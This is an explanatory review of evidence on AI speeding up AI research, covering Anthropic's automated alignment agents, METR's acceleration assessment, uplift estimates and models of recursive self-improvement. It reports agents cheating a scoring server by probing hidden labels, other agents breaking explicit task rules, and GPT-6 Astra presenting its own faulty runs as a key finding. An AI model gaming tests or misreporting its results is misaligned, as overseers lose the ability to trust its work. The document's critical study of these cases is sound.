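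The 0.97 is also a development score. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked and see the score each time, so the test data helped guide the search. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this and tested two of the agents' methods on other tasks, allowing changes only to the methods' settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in coding, about twice the coding result of the human-tuned methods. The second recovered 0.75 in maths but made the coding results worse.

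In a trial on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4, the method improved the score by only half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account describes this method as the agents' most effective, but the technical post identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had scored 0.78. The best method may therefore not have been tested at production scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that the trial failed because they used too crude a way of finding out which answer the large model preferred. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents started with.

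The agents also found ways to cheat. In maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student always choose that answer. In coding, where the student was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead. Others worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score went up. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries, but none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the tests, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

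People chose the problem and decided how to score it. Anthropic says it picked one that was "unusually well-suited to automation" because it had a single objective measure of success, and that most AI safety problems are much less tidy.

### Choosing the next step

Researchers constantly have to decide what to try next, usually without a server that can score the options. Anthropic tested this kind of judgement using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended questions, such as why a training run kept crashing. It selected 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It gave various Claude models the session up to that moment and asked them to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, given the whole session, including its outcome, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better.

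Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, the margin of error on each figure is roughly 8 or 9 percentage points, so Opus 4.5 was about even with the researchers' choices, and the later improvement is probably real.

Every moment in the test was one when the researcher had chosen poorly, so these figures don't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. A colleague, or the same researcher on another day, might have beaten the original choice just as often, but the experiment tested neither. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions beat those choices only about 20% of the time.

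Together, the two results give a rough idea of what would happen in ordinary work. Suppose a share q of all decisions are like the poor ones in the first set, and the rest are like the strong ones in the second. If the 20% figure applies to Mythos Preview, its overall chance of beating the researcher would be

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

This reaches 50% only when q is about 0.68. The researcher would have to choose poorly about two thirds of the time before replacing every choice with Claude's became a good bet. This is only an illustration, because many real decisions are neither clearly poor nor clearly strong.

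Hindsight may have exaggerated both results. The judge knew that the researcher's choice had led to a detour in the first set and had worked well in the second, which neither the researcher nor the model could have known at the time. This would make the model look better in the first set and worse in the second. It affects the comparison between models less, because they were all tested on the same 129 moments with the same kind of judge. The best-supported conclusion is therefore that Claude's suggestions improved over five months.

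That could be useful even if people remain better on average. An assistant that often notices when a researcher is about to waste hours of work is worth having, as long as the researcher can ignore its bad suggestions.

### Research without a score

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could handle a complete research question. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down the main question each paper set out to answer. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing to write their own papers on those questions. Because the originals were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers or have learned them in training. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

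The agents did all the engineering without human help, and the reviewers found some of their proposed directions impressive. But the agents quickly dropped those directions after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use the budget. They also broke explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be.

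The agents' own automated reviews picked up many of the problems that the experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings instead of running a better experiment. The research team disagreed about why. Some thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought they had committed to an early view and couldn't make good use of criticism.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also say that some of the team are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI, so they recruited collaborators with different views. A different agent program or a newer model might do better. The team spent over a hundred hours studying the logs, which are stronger evidence than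 the two rejections because they show specific mistakes that don't depend on a reviewer's taste.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, ran a broader test using its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the output against the standard it expects of its employees. The leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

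Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the job. The models tended to meet the easier requirements, such as suggesting promising research directions, and miss harder ones, such as turning those directions into workable experiments. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. Someone still has to find and fix the mistakes, which may take much of the time the model saved.

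In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to measure what other models could do. It set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed that finding.

In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with six models, including the new Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, so even the best benchmark results did not guarantee acceptable work.

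Epoch's test covers a small set of tasks at a single organisation, and Epoch set the standard itself. But another Epoch study reached a similar conclusion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports early results from a test called InnovationEval and concludes that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

### When the agent has to judge its own results

Kirgis and colleagues' agents handled all of the engineering and left much of their budget unspent, so neither a lack of technical skill nor a shortage of compute explains the failures. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tested agents on everything from the initial idea to the finished paper, also concludes that compute was not the bottleneck. It adds that an automated reviewer's scores aren't reliable enough to use on their own.

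The clearest difference is that the weak-to-strong project had a server that scored each experiment, while the open-ended tests did not. If an agent in the weak-to-strong project had a bad idea, the score stayed low and the agent had wasted only that experiment. It could keep going for days because it could always tell whether it was getting closer. Without such a score, an agent has to evaluate its own work. In the open-ended tests, some agents abandoned good ideas because of bad tests, while GPT-6 Astra mistook the result of a faulty test for a discovery.

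A task can suit an agent even if the method is unspecified, as long as success is easy to recognise. In an example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system with very little explanation. Nobody told Claude how to find the cause, but it could check each guess by seeing whether the jobs still crashed. It tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that caused the crash, then reproduced the fault reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

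Where experiments are cheap and scoring is reliable, many attempts may make up for poor judgement about which to try. Wen and colleagues argue that this could make "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, less important than a wide variety of ideas. They expect designing good evaluations to become the main bottleneck in AI safety research. But that also takes judgement and is hard to do well. In their own project, they tried to make the tests difficult to cheat, but the agents still found several ways that nobody had foreseen.

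People who agree about these results disagree about how much they limit AI research as a whole. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work Claude already does well. Kirgis and colleagues expect fast progress where agents can check the results, such as making existing systems cheaper and faster to run, but doubt that this will lead to explosive progress across the field. The disagreement depends on how much of AI research people can turn into problems with a reliable score, which the successes and failures so far don't settle.

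The range of tasks that AI can do is also growing. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. The same model still failed to design a clear graphic from examples of Epoch's style, because it included so much information that the result was hard to read.

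## How much AI is speeding up AI development

Most published figures on AI's role in AI development, such as code counts and staff surveys, describe how the work gets done. The rate at which new models improve is more relevant to how much AI is speeding up development, but it also depends on factors other than AI assistance.

### Code and agent hours

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged on average 8 times as much code per day into the company's codebase as they had in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. According to Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September, and output per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level.

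Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because a line count ignores quality. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what it implies about uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's useful output. Suppose that research depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, and that coding took half of the time before AI. In a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, each part then has an exponent of one half. If AI helps only with the code,

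uplift = √8 ≈ 2.8

The formula depends on an assumption about how far extra code can make up for a lack of other work, so Kwa also tried other assumptions. If extra code is of little use without more thinking and planning, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so each hour of coding must have become far more productive for them to produce eight times as much code. If code can replace much of the other work, they will have moved time towards coding, and a smaller speed-up per hour would explain the same increase.

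| How well code can replace other work | Coding speed-up per hour (8-fold rise) | Share of time now spent coding (8-fold rise) | Uplift for an 8-fold rise | Uplift for a 45-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 | 17% | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| Moderately, as in the formula above | 8 | 50% | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| Well | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 12.2 |

The uplift for an eightfold rise hardly changes between rows. Kwa shows that this is a coincidence, because the assumption stops mattering when the rise is close to e², or about 7.4. The last column applies the same formulas to Anthropic's later figure, a 45-fold rise. There the assumption matters a great deal, so the estimate of the uplift is much less precise.

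These estimates assume that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. When Kwa allowed for AI helping less with high-stakes code, the estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, and correcting for the middle of that range lowers the uplift to about 2. Researchers also use AI to produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for watching a long agent run.

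Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5. A colleague, Nate Rush, thinks this relies too heavily on a single metric. Rush argues that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code output is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of 1.6. Kwa's estimate could also be too low, because the model assumes that AI doesn't help with reading, planning or writing up results.

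Research speeds up less than researchers do, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that research speeds up by the uplift raised to the power 0.55, so an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. Eight times as much code may therefore mean less than twice as much progress, even before discounting wordy or unimportant code.

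OpenAI has published similar data on its own researchers. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026), by mid-August 2026 agents in OpenAI's research division ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used about $600 worth of model output a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000 worth.

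These figures measure what goes into research. They count an hour an agent spends on an approach that fails the same as an hour of useful work, and they include agents that other agents started. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers are also contributing code faster and running more experiments, but warns that overall progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics". A November follow-up, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, adds OpenAI's own version of the ECI, Epoch's combined benchmark score, so it covers the models as well as the research work.

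### What staff believe

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they would have without AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. That restriction is useful because it excludes extra code that nobody needed. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

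*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked for details that would help outsiders interpret the survey result, including the exact question and how long people spent on it. Redwood also suggested that Anthropic either say how seriously it takes such surveys or stop publishing them. METR (2026) similarly thought that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic's summary of that survey had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

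By October, staff were reporting an average speed-up of about 12 times from the best internal model. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says this figure came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence.

Developers can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In its 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools, then compared how long the two sets of tasks took. Because every developer worked under both conditions, the result didn't depend on whether better developers preferred AI. Afterwards the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually made them about 20% slower.

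The trial used tools from early 2025, around the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with them. It is therefore poor evidence about how much current agents help Anthropic's staff, though it is better evidence about the accuracy of self-reports. The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.2 divided by 0.8). If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor in March, their reported fourfold gain would have been about 2.7-fold, but nobody knows whether the error is the same for different people using much better tools.

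METR began a follow-up with newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that many more developers were refusing to take part than in 2025, because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are probably among the most likely to refuse, so the remaining sample would understate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who joined, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

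METR's researchers think AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they call their data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Developers' refusals to work without AI show that they value the tools, but not that the tools make them faster. METR's later pilot avoided such refusals by giving everyone AI and varying only the model they used on a fixed research task. That design can show how much better one model is than another, but it can't measure the total effect of AI because nobody works without it.

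In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If those models tend to overrate Claude's part in a project, the percentages will be too high, though the rise since February may still be real.

A share of the work is also different from a speed-up. If people would otherwise have done that 26% themselves, and supervising Claude took none of their time, the company would get through

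1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as much work. Supervision does take time, which lowers the figure, and Claude also helps with the work that people lead, which raises it. The estimate is more useful for tracking how people and AI divide the work than for judging how fast the models are improving.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the models themselves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR worked. Between 12 August and 29 October, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free model use for the analysis. One team member had turned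 down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

METR's access was unusually deep but limited. Anthropic could decline requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

The main public evidence comes from scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

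| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Much of the wider range comes from deciding how far apart to place easy, medium and hard tasks on the scale of an index like AECI, since there is no natural spacing between them. The further apart the hardest tasks are placed, the larger the improvement appears when a recent model starts passing them. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative scales fit the data about equally well, so AECI alone can't show whether the pace has barely changed or nearly tripled.

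METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The main analysis may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that it could not publish, and most but not all of the team agreed with the judgement, which applies to well-specified tasks. News coverage tended to omit this qualification. For example, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Agents do far better on problems with a clear score than on open-ended ones, so a doubling on well-specified tasks does not guarantee the same on open-ended work.

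### How much of the increase comes from AI

METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

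If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, the pace without AI's contribution would be 1.2 times the old one. AI then multiplies progress by

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

The same share gives a factor of about 1.2 if the overall pace is 1.3, and about 2.1 if the overall pace is 3. So even if METR's central figures are exactly right, they don't support the claim that AI has doubled the speed of AI development.

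AI is speeding up AI development mostly by helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

The evidence behind the 80% is hard to check. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but agreed with many of its conclusions.

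Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that its redacted case is stronger than its public one. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Readers have some reason to trust METR's judgement because, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it doesn't seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. But METR also pointed out that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

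METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August, which described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

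The estimate of 1.97 is less than 2, but its uncertainty is many times larger than the difference. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to 2. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative, which seems right. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

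### From faster models to faster researchers

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than that, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

A model's capability depends on how much compute goes into training and on how well the company's methods, which researchers improve, use that compute. Suppose better methods and more compute each supplied half of the earlier progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, because they must supply all of the added progress. If methods supplied two thirds of the earlier progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up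 and about AI's share of it.

Improving the methods takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra compute, the required uplift is the square of the speed-up in methods, so between 4 and 9. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because a company that has been moving faster for months has used up more of the easy ideas.

That is close to the 12 from Anthropic's Slack polls, which Cotra finds surprising. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures are so uncertain. Squaring magnifies any error in the speed-up. If the true speed-up in methods were 1.5, the required uplift would be only 2.25 before the adjustment for harder ideas, which is within the range Kwa got from code. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, applied directly to a doubling of research progress, gives an uplift of 3.5. The calculation is a good reason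 not to assume that doubled progress means doubled productivity, but it can't establish how much more productive the researchers are.

### Other explanations for the faster trend

AECI scores could have risen faster for reasons that have little to do with AI's help. Of these, METR most confidently rejects faster growth in training compute. Compute kept growing, but METR did not find that it grew faster than before.

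A change in the type of model is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Mythos Preview, which arrived in April 2026, belonged to a new class above Anthropic's Opus models. In Anthropic's own tests, it was 5.8 points above the earlier trend, while Opus 4.7, which followed shortly, was only about 1 point above. Moving to a bigger class of model can produce a single jump, which looks like a faster trend when a straight line is drawn through it. The result can also depend heavily on where the new line starts. With the data it had in April, Anthropic got an acceleration of 1.9 when the line started at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 when it started at the next model, Opus 4.6.

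dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's graph with a jump at Mythos. The later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one. METR likewise found that newer, unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a jump alone. A bigger class of model probably accounts for part of the acceleration, then, but not all of it.

Adding those recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once at Mythos and then continued at its old rate. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend. Including them is sensible, since a model can help with research for months before anyone outside the company uses it. But they may not all be independent evidence. dprkay noticed that two of them have the same dates as public models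 and suspects that each matching pair is two versions of one underlying model.

Human discoveries could also have caused some of the rise. Anthropic attributed the April jump to "specific human research advances made without meaningful assistance from the models then available", as quoted in a forum thread started by andsoitis. This is consistent with METR's view that AI's share was smaller at first and grew later. It is also a reason not to attribute all of the increase since October 2025 to AI.

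A human discovery had already sped up the field. In 2024, companies began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the pace of progress had changed by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checking how well they predicted the next six months. On three of four measures (the ECI, METR's measure of task length and an index of maths benchmarks), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the exact shape of the acceleration is uncertain.

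The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and companies have not trained them for these conditions. Epoch had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could have missed a change. Still, the other three measures concentrate on programming and maths, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning works best, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

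The change is most striking in METR's task-length measure, which estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has an even chance of completing. Claude Opus 3 could manage tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks two years later. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months, down from seven. *METR Time Horizons* reports roughly tenfold annual growth, up from roughly threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute and can no longer expand so quickly.

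This earlier acceleration matters because agents were then too weak to have caused it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a pseudonymous author's thread begun in 2024 and still updated, separates the ECI by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled in speed. The change METR found may therefore be the same boost from reasoning training, reaching Anthropic a year later.

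Combined trends can hide differences between companies. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. Combined revenue growth across the leading AI companies rose from 3.2 times a year in 2024 to an annual rate of 8 times in 2026, but OpenAI had been growing at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at about 10. Growth in the total sped up largely because Anthropic, the faster-growing company, became a bigger part of it.

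Benchmarks also add some uncertainty. Companies may train models for the kinds of tasks in an index, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the gaps between its best models harder to measure. Anthropic's progress also seems to have been slow for a while before late 2025, so a return to its normal pace would look like an acceleration.

The late arrival of reasoning training is the rival explanation that fits the public data best, since it accounts for both the size and the timing of the change. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit by October 2026. If reasoning training is the cause, the trend should hold steady from here, whereas growing help from AI should make Anthropic's scores rise even faster. Another test is whether OpenAI's progress speeds up a second time, as it should if agents are the cause. Its agents began running for more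 hours than its researchers worked only in June 2026, so models that benefited from most of the agents' work had barely begun to appear by the autumn.

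## Whether the gains could compound into general self-improvement

Even if AI development at Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, as METR estimates, it may not speed up any further. Suppose that what used to be a year's worth of progress now takes six months. If the pace stays the same, every later year's worth also takes six months. But if each year's worth doubles the pace again, the first takes six months, the next three, the next one and a half, and so on, and all of them together take no more than twelve months. Someone who has measured only the first six months can't tell which is happening.

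Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a reproduction number to describe whether gains compound. The number is the strength of the feedback from better AI to faster research, divided by the rate at which further research gets harder. It works like k, which Yudkowsky borrowed from nuclear reactors. A gain leads to larger gains in later development cycles if the number is above one, and its effects fade if the number is below one. In Burtsev's basic model, hiring people or buying chips speeds everything up without changing this number. A company can therefore progress very quickly with a number below one, and progress may look ordinary for some time after the number passes one.

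### A loop with three links

Cunningham and colleagues worked out what researchers would have to measure to tell the two apart. Their September 2026 model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which is high when a developer needs little training compute to reach a given level of capability. Researchers raise it by finding better methods, and they tend to find the easy ones first. In fields from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more researchers, and studies of software and AI suggest the same pattern there. If a fixed number of people did all the work, progress would slow.

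AI adds a loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%:

- **r**, the return to research, is the long-run gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Research effort combines people, AI researchers and compute for experiments.
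- **s** is the gain in research effort from a 1% rise in capability.
- **c** is the gain in capability from a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency.

Progress keeps accelerating without growing inputs from outside if

r × s × c > 1

If the product is below one, each round of gains is outweighed by the added difficulty of the next, and growth slows. At exactly one, growth is exponential. Above one, the growth rate keeps rising, as Good assumed it would. These outcomes apply when the number of people and chips is fixed, so a company with a product of 0.5 can still speed up for years if it keeps buying chips.

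### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimated r by comparing the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research inputs. Each has roughly tripled every year, so r is about ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

They measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Multiplying training compute by e (about 2.72) has been associated with a rise of about 6.5 points. If better algorithms raise capability as much as extra compute does, c is 6.5, and doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

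There was almost no direct evidence for s, so they calculated the value that would bring the product to one:

s = 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Each ECI point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

The threshold comes from two effects of doubling algorithmic efficiency. When r is 1, researchers then need twice the effort to maintain the same growth rate. The doubling also adds 4.5 ECI points. If each point raises research effort by 15%, effort roughly doubles and the growth rate holds. At 9% per point, effort rises by only about half, so growth slows.

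The 9% is a rough estimate of the gain per point so far. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly benefit engineers. If uplift has since risen to 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated for Mythos Preview, the gain per point was ln 4 / 16, or about 9%. The product is then about 0.56, well below one.

Changing one input at a time shows how much depends on each:

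| Inputs | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain | r × s × c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year, not 3-fold | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% | 0.47 |
| Staff uplift is 2.5, not 4 | 15% | 6% | 0.37 |
| Research effort rises only with the square root of staff uplift | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |

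The tenfold and 2.5-fold growth rates both come from published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The tenfold estimate puts the loop above the threshold, so the conclusion depends heavily on a quantity that outsiders can't measure well. The last row accounts for research also needing compute, which a more productive engineer doesn't supply. Combining this adjustment with tenfold growth brings the product back down to 0.59.

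The estimate also predates METR's November findings and averages over more than a year, during which s was probably rising. By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting an uplift of about 12, three times the earlier figure. If both figures were right and research effort rose in proportion, each ECI point raised research effort by more than 15%, unless Anthropic's best model gained more than about 7 points between the two polls. The polls are too informal to show that the loop has passed one, but they are a good reason not to treat 9% as current.

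### Two other estimates

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider what would happen once AI could do all AI research. Better software would then directly expand the research workforce, so whether progress accelerated would depend mainly on r. They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

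These figures don't contradict Cunningham and colleagues' result. With their 9% estimate, r would have to be above about 1.8 for the present loop to exceed one, because AI still contributes to research mostly by helping people. An r that is too low for self-sustaining acceleration now could be high enough after full automation. Chan and colleagues say productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

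*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects to models that assume enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli argues that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks AI can do from the amount of work it can do with a given stock of chips.

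AI's capability (the range of tasks it can do) and its efficiency (how little compute it needs to run) both have to improve quickly. Otherwise, progress is limited by the tasks left to people if capability lags, or by a fixed stock of chips having to cover more and more work if efficiency does. Each has its own return to research, and progress accelerates only if both returns exceed one. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide ranges that include values well below one. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations.

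The model leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments, so the 49% is not a forecast. The more useful result is that the growth rate of efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this growth rate differ by a factor of ten.

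### From a doubling to superintelligence within a year

Cotra estimated that AI must have given Anthropic's researchers roughly a tenfold uplift to double the pace of progress. Cotra calls this a "time warp", in which each researcher gets ten days of work and thought for every day that passes outside. The extra time is far more useful than ten colleagues, who have to coordinate and may duplicate each other's work.

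The estimate assumes that AI caused the whole doubling, which goes further than METR does. If AI multiplied progress by only about 1.7, as METR's central figures imply, the same calculation gives a required uplift of roughly 4 to 6 instead of 4 to 9, before the adjustment for harder ideas.

In May 2026, Todd did a similar calculation in reverse, using uplift to estimate the pace of progress. An uplift of 1.6, then Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for Anthropic, would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic expected even a fourfold uplift to less than double the pace. Cotra's assumptions about compute and labour give nearly the same results, with progress 1.13 to 1.18 times as fast for an uplift of 1.6 and 1.5 to 1.67 times as fast for an uplift of 4. Todd and Cotra reached different conclusions mainly because Cotra used a much higher figure for the pace of progress, taken from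 METR's report.

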